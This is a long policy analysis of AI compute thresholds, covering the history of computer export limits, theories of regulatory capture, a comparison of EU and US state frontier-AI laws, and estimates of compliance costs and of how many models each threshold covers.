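| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Congress added a stricter rule in 1997, after reports that Russian nuclear laboratories had obtained American machines. An exporter had to notify the government ten days before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those 50 countries, and needed a licence if one of several departments objected. After delivery, officials had to visit the buyer to check that the computer was where it should be. Congress also made the president wait 180 days before raising the 2,000 MTOPS threshold.

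Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for homes and offices that exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, on 31 August 1999. President Clinton had announced in July that he would raise the threshold to 6,500, but the waiting period delayed the change until January 2000. Until then, a rule that Congress had written with weapons laboratories in mind covered a computer that people bought for editing photographs. Apple promoted the restriction in a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the G4 and a narrator said the government had classified it as a weapon.

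So the fear has some basis. Nobody meant to regulate desktops, but the technology improved faster than Congress allowed the limit to rise. The consequences were mild, though. The rule applied to exporters, so an American could buy a G4 and take it home without telling anyone. The government also raised the limit in response, and by 2002 it was 95 times the lower of the 1995 limits. Enforcing the old limit made little sense once many countries could buy or build machines that exceeded it. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective, partly because buyers could link weaker computers together.

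Fixed AI thresholds have the same problem, since they cover more models over time. Epoch AI, a research group, counts xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. All of them would still take a great deal of equipment to train, so the threshold would affect more companies but not households. The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, as the government did with MTOPS.

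In the 1990s officials could raise the limit because they had decided that the slower machines no longer mattered, or that they couldn't control them anyway. Someone who believes that a certain level of AI ability could kill everyone can't reason like that. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for that ability every year, the limit has to come down. MIRI's proposal lets the members change the numbers after the agreement takes effect.

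Governments do sometimes lower a limit. After the Commerce Department first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese buyers. A year later, the Department rewrote the rule to cover those chips and a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 4090, because officials thought the old limit was letting dangerous capability through. They added the exception for consumer cards in the same rule, so they had noticed the problem, but it still took only a year for a rule about data centers to reach a product for gamers.

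In 1997 Congress made it slow to relax a limit on computers. A law on AI chips could do the reverse by letting officials raise a limit at once but requiring a public vote of the legislature before they lower it or apply it to consumer hardware. A frightened legislature could still vote for the tighter rule, but the owners of ordinary computers would at least have time to object.

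## What regulatory capture is and how a threshold could cause it

Officials who can raise or lower a limit on compute also decide which companies it covers, and those companies have money at stake. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes critics' fear that lawmakers who know little about AI will turn to the leading companies for help, and that the result will be "guardrails that double as moats". The phrase combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that a rule shields incumbents from challengers, and the other is that the incumbents got it written that way. The rule is a case of regulatory capture only if the second claim is true, though a rule that shields incumbents by accident may still be a bad one.

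### From Stigler to a standard of proof

The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits most from it, contrary to the common assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. One of his examples was the quota on oil imports, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was roughly $25 per person, too little to make most people campaign against it, while each oil company had a great deal to gain. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer.

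Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He added that regulation often slows the growth of new firms. Slower growth is closer to what a compute threshold might cause, since anyone may start an AI company and the duties begin only when it trains a large model.

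Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket faults him for claiming too much. His colleague Sam Peltzman made the theory less absolute in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), which describes a politician who wants support from both consumers and producers and so gives neither side everything it wants. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later pointed out that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favor large firms. For example, big drug companies can afford to prove a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can.

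Benefit to large firms is therefore a poor test of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a stricter one. They define capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who claims that this has happened should show three things:

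1. what the public interest requires, stated definitely enough that somebody could prove it wrong;
2. that the policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's;
3. that the industry meant to cause this shift, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator isn't enough to prove that it did. Carpenter and Moss compare such a motive to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which would justify investigating the son but not convicting him. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision and gradually adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have often quoted his letter as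 evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss say it is only a prediction by someone who may have had an interest in the matter. They think the airline board probably comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove.

The public interest is also hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the purposes of the laws Congress has passed. That works when an agency departs from a law's purpose to favor an industry, but it works badly when the legislature wrote the compute threshold into the law, because companies may have influenced the legislature. A better benchmark would be the risk the law aims to reduce. Developers whose models pose similar risks should have similar duties, and the harm those duties prevent should outweigh their cost.

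Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $100 million a year to the public, and industry influence cuts this to $60 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, and the public would lose if the rule were repealed. If the influence instead turned the benefit into a loss of $20 million a year, the capture would be strong, and the public would do better with no rule or a completely new one. Proof that AI companies shaped a threshold in their favor is therefore not enough to show that the government should abolish it.

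Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. An AI company might get a threshold raised so high that it covers none of the company's models. Its challengers would escape the duties too, so this is nearly the opposite of protecting incumbents from competition. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter say that the older account, in which powerful incumbents buy barriers to entry, is increasingly hard to reconcile with the facts, partly because regulators for a single industry have become less common. Compute thresholds may be an exception, since they apply to one industry with a few very large firms.

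### Accidents, failed lobbying and shared interests

In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms. They concluded that regulation had become a way to take wealth from rivals. Carpenter and Moss object that a statistical pattern can't show what anyone intended. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some. A compute threshold might likewise burden a small company only because lawmakers overlooked the company. Its complaint would be just as valid, but lawmakers could correct the mistake without assuming that anyone had corrupted them.

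Lobbying that fails isn't capture either, because the policy hasn't changed. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* reports 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture, drawn from 100 articles published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. These cases are worth investigating, but a report that a company pressed for a change doesn't establish that the change happened, that the company caused it or that it harmed the public.

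Some scholars define capture more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, start-ups winning an exemption from a compute threshold would also count as capture.

A company may also want a rule that is good for the public. The economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the American limits on workplace cotton dust once they met them. He presumed that they liked the barrier to newcomers, who would have to pay for the same improvements. Carpenter and Moss answer that the limits could also have survived through inertia or public support. An AI company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities has a commercial reason to want a rule that makes its rivals do the same. If the tests prevent harm,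 the company's motive doesn't make the rule worse.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares the strategy in its title with predatory pricing, in which a large firm cuts its prices to drive out smaller ones. The large firm loses money faster than its smaller rivals and may never recover it. If it raises their costs instead, they produce less, and it can immediately charge more or take a larger share of the market without having to drive anyone out. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leading firm.

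The leading firm gains as long as the price rises by more than its own average cost. If it sells the same quantity x as before, its profit changes by

x × (Δp − ΔAC)

where Δp is the rise in the price and ΔAC the rise in the firm's average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the rivals' cost per unit and 20 cents to the leading firm's. If the price rises by 50 cents, the leading firm earns 30 cents more on every unit.

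The duties above a compute threshold work differently, because much of their cost is fixed. A developer writes one safety plan for a model whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive for a challenger to answer one more question, so it gives the challenger no direct reason to charge more or serve fewer people. The incumbent gains mainly if the cost makes a challenger leave the market, stay out or put off training a larger model.

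### Bootleggers and Baptists

When Bruce Yandle joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would get rid of costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this by analogy with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal liquor without competition from the bars. The Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists* quotes his conclusion that social regulation lasts when "two distinctly different groups" demand it.

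The R Street Institute applies the theory to AI and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The large developers would presumably be the bootleggers, but unlike Yandle's bootleggers, who ignore the closing law, they are above the threshold and must carry out the duties. They profit only if the duties hurt their rivals more.

The theory also can't settle whether the Baptists are right, because the effect of Sunday closing on drunkenness doesn't depend on who profits from it. But it gives lawmakers a reason to check the details of a rule. Safety advocates and incumbents might both support mandatory tests, but only the incumbents could gain from an expensive test that finds nothing.

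### A duty that costs $6 million

Suppose that the duties above a compute threshold cost every developer $6 million a year. The figures in the table are invented, and actual costs depend on the law. The last column applies if the government removes the exemption for small models and gives every developer the same duties.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost with the threshold | Cost without the exemption |
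|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up below the line | $5 million | Nothing | 120% of revenue |
| Laboratory below the line | $60 million | Nothing | 10% |
| Company just above the line | $100 million | 6% | 6% |
| Challenger above the line | $600 million | 1% | 1% |
| Incumbent | $40 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

The company just above the line would probably lose out, because it pays 400 times as large a share of its revenue as the incumbent and may compete with developers just below the line that pay nothing. The start-up also pays nothing, and it would go bankrupt if the government removed the exemption. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that if direct tests of what models can do replaced thresholds, somebody would have to test every new model, which many start-ups couldn't afford.

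Critics who want no duties at all can answer that they aren't proposing to extend them to start-ups. Compared with no rule, the threshold makes the start-up worse off only if it might cross it. If investors see a 10% chance of that, the expected cost is $600,000 for each year the start-up would spend above the threshold. Repeal would save the larger challenger and the incumbent $6 million a year each.

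The incumbent would need only 0.015% more revenue to recover its costs, so even a slight reduction in competition could make the duties profitable. But a cost of 1% of revenue is unlikely to stop a fast-growing challenger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that an organization's capacity to comply probably grows with its resources, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what development costs. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), so $6 million would be 6% of the cost of one such run.

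That share grows if the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. If the price of training fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $34 million after three years, and a year's compliance would come to about 17% of that. Less wealthy companies could then afford training runs above the threshold, and the duties would burden them more. The cost of compliance also depends on what the law requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that having to register a large system with the government has little downside on its own, and a registration form should cost far less than $6 million.

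### Staying below the line

A threshold could also help incumbents if challengers avoid crossing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks change gradually, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer plans to use 9 × 10²⁵. Adding 20% more compute would change the risk only a little, but the developer would take on the full $6 million cost of the duties. If the larger model would earn only an extra $4 million a year, the developer will build the smaller one. An incumbent that expects billions from its next model will cross the threshold anyway and face a weaker competitor.

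Size thresholds in other industries offer some evidence on how often firms hold back like this. An AI developer may lose less by holding back than a firm that can grow only by hiring or building. It can improve its methods, or train the model on answers from an older one, and the European Commission doesn't count the computing power used to train that older model. A developer that needs a much larger model could still sell itself to an incumbent rather than take on the duties alone.

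### Setting the line and the standards

Incumbents could seek a threshold low enough to cover their challengers, or try to keep an existing one from rising. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* assumes that the threshold will rise over time so that it covers only a small number of leading models. A challenger that takes two years to match today's leaders may then escape the duties, but if incumbents block the increase, it takes on duties that lawmakers designed for the leaders.

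But an old threshold isn't proof that anyone blocked a change. Transformer acknowledges that better algorithms might even be a reason to lower the threshold. Yandle argues that regulators like simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave them fewer decisions to get wrong. They may therefore keep an outdated number without encouragement from industry.

Stigler found that small firms also influence political decisions, and that they have more weight in them than their market share would give them. Under the original oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest could import only 3.8%. Lobbying by small developers may similarly be part of the reason a compute threshold exempts them.

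Incumbents may have more influence over the standards and audits that put the duties into practice. *Law Proofing the Future* cites Thomas Metcalf's argument that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. A regulator that can't tell a good safety test from a bad one will probably ask the people who run such tests. If it then adopts a leading company's procedure as the standard, that company has little more to do to comply, while a challenger with a different method has to start again.

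An audit requirement could have the same effect if only a few auditors qualify and the incumbents have already hired them. Auditors who depend on the incumbents' fees might also become lenient. That would endanger the public, but challengers could benefit from the leniency too, so it would be corrosive capture rather than a barrier to competition.

### What would confirm or refute the claim

The capture claim implies things that people can check in legislative records, company accounts and the market.

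| What to examine | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | It departs from the evidence on risk in a way that helps incumbents | It follows published evidence, and officials move it when the evidence changes |
| Company conduct | Incumbents asked for the feature that hurts challengers, and lawmakers then added it | Incumbents opposed that feature, or asked for it and didn't get it |
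| Standards and audits | They copy one company's procedures, or cost a lot and reduce little risk | Developers can comply in several ways, and the tests find real dangers |
| Compliance costs | Companies just above the line pay a large share of their revenue or training budget | The costs are trivial compared with the cost of training |
| Challengers | More of them stop below the line, sell out or leave than in similar places without a threshold | They grow past the line as often as they would without it |

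Evidence about costs and challengers can show that a threshold entrenches incumbents, but showing capture also requires evidence of what the companies did. An incumbent's public support for a threshold is weak evidence of capture, because the company might support a good rule as well as a bad one. Its opposition is stronger evidence against capture, though a company can denounce a bill in public while privately asking for changes that hurt its rivals.

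The most revealing evidence of capture is a feature that the law's public purpose can't explain. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, partly to protect the roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroads. The number of stations a truck served made no difference to the damage it did to a mile of road. Stigler considered the railroads' part in this beyond dispute. An AI law would deserve similar suspicion if it permanently exempted models already on the market but covered new ones with the same compute and abilities. If a threshold treated old and new models alike, a critic would need evidence from the drafting of the law or from the duties it imposed.

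## Whom today's threshold laws cover and what compliance costs

Three American states regulate developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but nearly all the expensive requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue condition, so its law is more likely to burden a small competitor.

### Five laws compared

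| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue condition | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | The Commission, unless the Parliament or member states object |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Over $500 million for the main duties | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
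| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Same | Similar to California's, plus a filing with the state and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | The legislature |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | Same | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ or more, plus criteria set by the science minister | None for the safety duties | Assess and reduce risks, manage incidents, report the results to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | The government, by decree |

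The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors that order. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states share both the threshold and the revenue condition. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists a further condition in New York, more than $100 million in compute costs. That condition was in the version New York's legislature passed in 2025, but lawmakers probably removed it when they overhauled the act the next year.

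California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, but developers don't have to publish a safety framework until January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table lists the Illinois penalties from the bill as the state Senate passed it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in these states can use, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

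South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, has the weakest penalties. A developer that neglects the safety duties can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem, and the fine is too small to matter to anyone who can afford 10²⁶ FLOP of computing. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The EU's penalties are far heavier. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under the Act as first adopted, the maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% of its 2024 revenue of about $350 billion would be about $10.5 billion. For developers with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum stays at €15 million, so a developer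 with €50 million in turnover could in theory lose 30% of it.

None of the five laws requires a developer to get a permit before training. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The developer may argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk.

### What a smaller developer owes in Illinois

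Under the Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer's duties depend heavily on its revenue. A developer above 10²⁶ FLOP but below $500 million in revenue must publish a short report on each new model, with facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A model card, the description many developers already publish, is enough if it contains these facts. The developer must also report serious incidents and may not punish whistleblowers.

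A developer above both limits must write a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. It must send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. Each year it pays for an audit by someone with no financial interest in the company, and it also pays a share of the state's costs of administering the law. The bill's civil penalties for missing reports and audits apply only to these large developers.

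A company with $100 million in revenue would therefore have very few obligations under the state laws, even if it trained a model above the threshold. In the earlier example of a duty that costs every developer $6 million, such a company fared worst among those that had to pay. It could still face the whole cost under EU law. A small laboratory inside a large group can't use the state exemption, because the states also count affiliates' revenue.

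The way the bill divides the state's costs could favor bigger companies. Each large developer pays a "pro rata" share, but the bill doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue. If the work costs Illinois $2 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $400,000. That is 0.08% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million, and a negligible fraction for Alphabet.

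### Smaller and modified models in the EU

The EU also has a second, much lower threshold. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can do a wide range of tasks, as Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains. Its developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL reported finding 39 of these summaries in August and another 20 models that, in its view, should have had one. So the lower threshold covers at least several dozen models, not counting older ones that have until 2027 to comply.

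The guidelines also cover people who modify somebody else's model, but they become responsible as developers only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so someone modifying it would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the threshold. That would cost about $9 million at the chip price that Heim and Koessler assume. A university or hobbyist who fine-tunes the model will use far less compute than that.

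The Illinois bill is less clear about fine-tuning. It counts the compute for "the original training run" together with any later changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Under a literal reading, someone who spends $100 fine-tuning an open-weight model that already exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP has trained a frontier model. A better reading is that the person must use that much compute themselves, since the bill defines a frontier developer as someone who trains such a model "using computing power" above the threshold. If a court adopted the literal reading, the lighter duties would limit the burden, but a rule like the EU's one-third test would remove the doubt.

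The EU exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, but only if their model poses no systemic risk. Its strictest duties apply even to developers that publish their model's parameters, so a developer that gives its model away may have to pay for tests and security without any sales to cover the cost.

The EU also gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This does little to protect incumbents, because a company needs a new model long before that deadline to stay competitive.

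### How many models and developers

Epoch AI's public list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, contains 33 models from 12 developers. The latest model is from mid-2025. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and the American start-up Inflection made two each, and Nvidia, Huawei, ByteDance and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one each. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed the threshold, so even specialists can't always tell from outside a company whether its models are covered.

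The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, expected about 5 to 15 developers to face the strictest duties. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they worried that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might soon cover developers well behind the leaders. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

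By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission hasn't named the companies, and receiving a request for information doesn't mean a company is above the threshold. But the number that replied is at least twice the upper end of the drafters' estimate.

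Far fewer models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had two, xAI's Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Crowell & Moring still counted only a handful in mid-2026. The true number may be higher, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. The largest run in Epoch's data is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The number of models above the threshold will rise because the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP today and increases its compute at that rate will reach 10²⁶ in about 17 months. The size of the rise is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 30 models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and gives a range of 61 to 528 for 2030.

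Most of those models won't be near the frontier. In the middle scenario, 235 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, but only about 11 models released that year use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest training run. The revenue condition in the American states will protect many of the developers that trail the leaders, but they will have no comparable protection in the EU unless the Commission raises the threshold.

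### The smaller developers above the EU threshold

Mistral is the clearest example of a European challenger that the EU's threshold covers. It was less than a year old when it released Mistral Large in February 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold, and Mistral's chief executive said it cost less than €20 million. Mistral later trained a model with about twice as much compute. It also signed the EU's code of practice, but Meta did not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

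Zhipu's prospectus for a Hong Kong share listing reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) and research and development spending of about 2.2 billion yuan ($300 million). If compliance cost $6 million, it would take 14% of the revenue but add only 2% to the research budget. The second figure is a better guide to whether Zhipu could bear the cost, because investors were already funding large losses. The EU's duties apply to Zhipu only if it offers the model there. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

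Epoch's list includes the open-weight models Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, Nemotron-4 340B, from Nvidia, and Mistral Large 2, whose free licence covers only research. Meta and Nvidia can easily pay for compliance, but paying would be harder for an open-weight developer without another business to support it.

No university appears on the list, but one academic project came close. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at an estimated six operations per parameter per token. A similar model trained with 60% more compute would face the EU's strictest duties. New York's act, as lawmakers first passed it, exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

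### What compliance costs

There is no official estimate of what the duties above these thresholds cost. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment accompanied the first draft of the AI Act, which had no duties for general-purpose models. A supporting study estimated that a company selling "high-risk" AI, such as software for screening job applicants, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system. That covers procedures and paperwork, but not testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

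In 2025, Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, asked several language models how many hours complying with New York's original bill would take. Their estimates for the first year ranged from roughly 1,000 to 2,800 hours, or about one full-time employee's work. At $150 an hour, that would cost $150,000 to $420,000. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, and New York has since rewritten the bill. Illinois's audit requirement doesn't start until 2028, so nobody has paid for one of those audits yet.

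A lean developer might spend $2 million a year on compliance, with three employees at $300,000 each, $500,000 for an audit, and $600,000 for lawyers, fees and outside tests. A more thorough one might spend $15 million, with 20 specialists at $500,000 each, $2 million for the audit, and $3 million for the rest. These amounts are assumptions, chosen to be far enough apart that the real cost probably lies between them.

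Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that training costs $7–10 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70–100 million for 10²⁶. Harned reports these figures in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, and they agree with Heim and Koessler's. The table compares both budgets with these training costs and with revenue.

| Compared with | Lean budget, $2 million | Thorough budget, $15 million |
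|---|---|---|
| One training run at 10²⁵ FLOP | 20–29% | 150–214% |
| One training run at 10²⁶ FLOP | 2–3% | 15–21% |
| Revenue of $500 million | 0.4% | 3% |
| Alphabet's 2024 revenue | 0.0006% | 0.004% |

At the EU's threshold, a year of thorough compliance could cost more than the training run. That might well deter a company that wanted to train one model of that size and sell it cheaply. For Mistral Large, the smaller compliance budget would have been about 9% of what Mistral spent on training, and the thorough one about 68%. Under the state laws, the expensive duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and at that level even the thorough budget would be 3% of revenue.

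For a developer that would test its model and secure its parameters anyway, the law adds only the cost of reports, audits and fees. The largest companies already publish safety frameworks and test results, so the law adds less to their costs than to those of a newcomer, which might have to hire its first safety team. But a newcomer can copy the published frameworks that the leaders had to invent.

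Entering the market also costs more than a single training run, because a company has to pay researchers, run many experiments before the final training, and then buy computing power to serve its customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that training with 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them for months. At $30,000 each, 200,000 chips cost $6 billion, so $15 million a year is a minor expense for anyone planning to compete at that level.

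### Concentration before the laws

Frontier AI was concentrated before any of these duties applied. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list, nearly all of which came out before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026, and no similar American state law was in force when the EU duties began.

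Ownership of chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and about 71% by the end of 2025. A compute threshold is very unlikely to have caused this, because it puts duties on people who train models, and these companies bought most of their chips to rent out or to serve their own users. One Amazon data center that Anthropic uses has the computing capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. At 35% of peak speed, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days.

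A challenger can also leave the frontier without being forced out by regulation, as Inflection did. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and trained a model with about 10²⁵ FLOP. In March 2024, before the AI Act became law, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Inflection then turned to selling AI tools to businesses.

A critic can reply that if only a dozen companies can afford to compete, losing one to compliance costs matters more than it would in a market with hundreds. That is a good reason to keep the duties cheap for the smallest of these companies, but repealing the thresholds would not lower the main barrier, which is the price of computing power.

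### Does compute still track ability?

A threshold that no longer picked out the most capable models would impose these costs for little benefit. Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made this case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with more than 20 times as many parameters. By the rule of six, training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so the weaker model used about five times as much compute. Hooker also argued that better data, post-training and tool use add abilities that training FLOP doesn't measure. She thought governments had given little justification for the thresholds they chose.

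Her example compares models released seven months apart, and the newer one used better methods and far more training text per parameter. The comparison shows that a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated, but compute could still separate leading models from small ones released at the same time, which is what Heim and Koessler want a threshold to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim wrote with Matteo Pistillo and others, defends thresholds on the same ground.

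When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Ability and compute were therefore closely related among those models, but not closely enough for a compute threshold to sort the models near it by ability. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold, but performed like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above it. Epoch didn't use the method for reasoning models, where the relationship may differ.

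Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, objects to the incentives that compute thresholds create. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, his 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, contrasts them with American banking rules based on a bank's size. Banks want to grow, whereas every AI developer already tries to cut its compute costs, and a threshold adds another reason to do so. He thinks lawmakers face two bad choices. If they keep raising the threshold, it will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones build equally capable models with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

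His second prediction is coming true in the EU, but the American states have avoided it in a way he didn't discuss. They can leave the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP without placing heavy duties on every company that passes it, because a revenue condition exempts small companies from those duties. This makes the laws fairer to challengers, but his first objection still applies. A small company with modest revenue may build a dangerous model, and the states would then require little more than a short report.

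Transformer defended thresholds later the same year. It argued that leading models arrive in waves, with similar compute and abilities within each wave, so regulators could set a threshold just above one wave, test the next, and raise the threshold if they found nothing dangerous. The waves have since become harder to see. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute for pre-training than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had too few chips to scale up pre-training while serving its users, and post-training offered similar gains for much less money.

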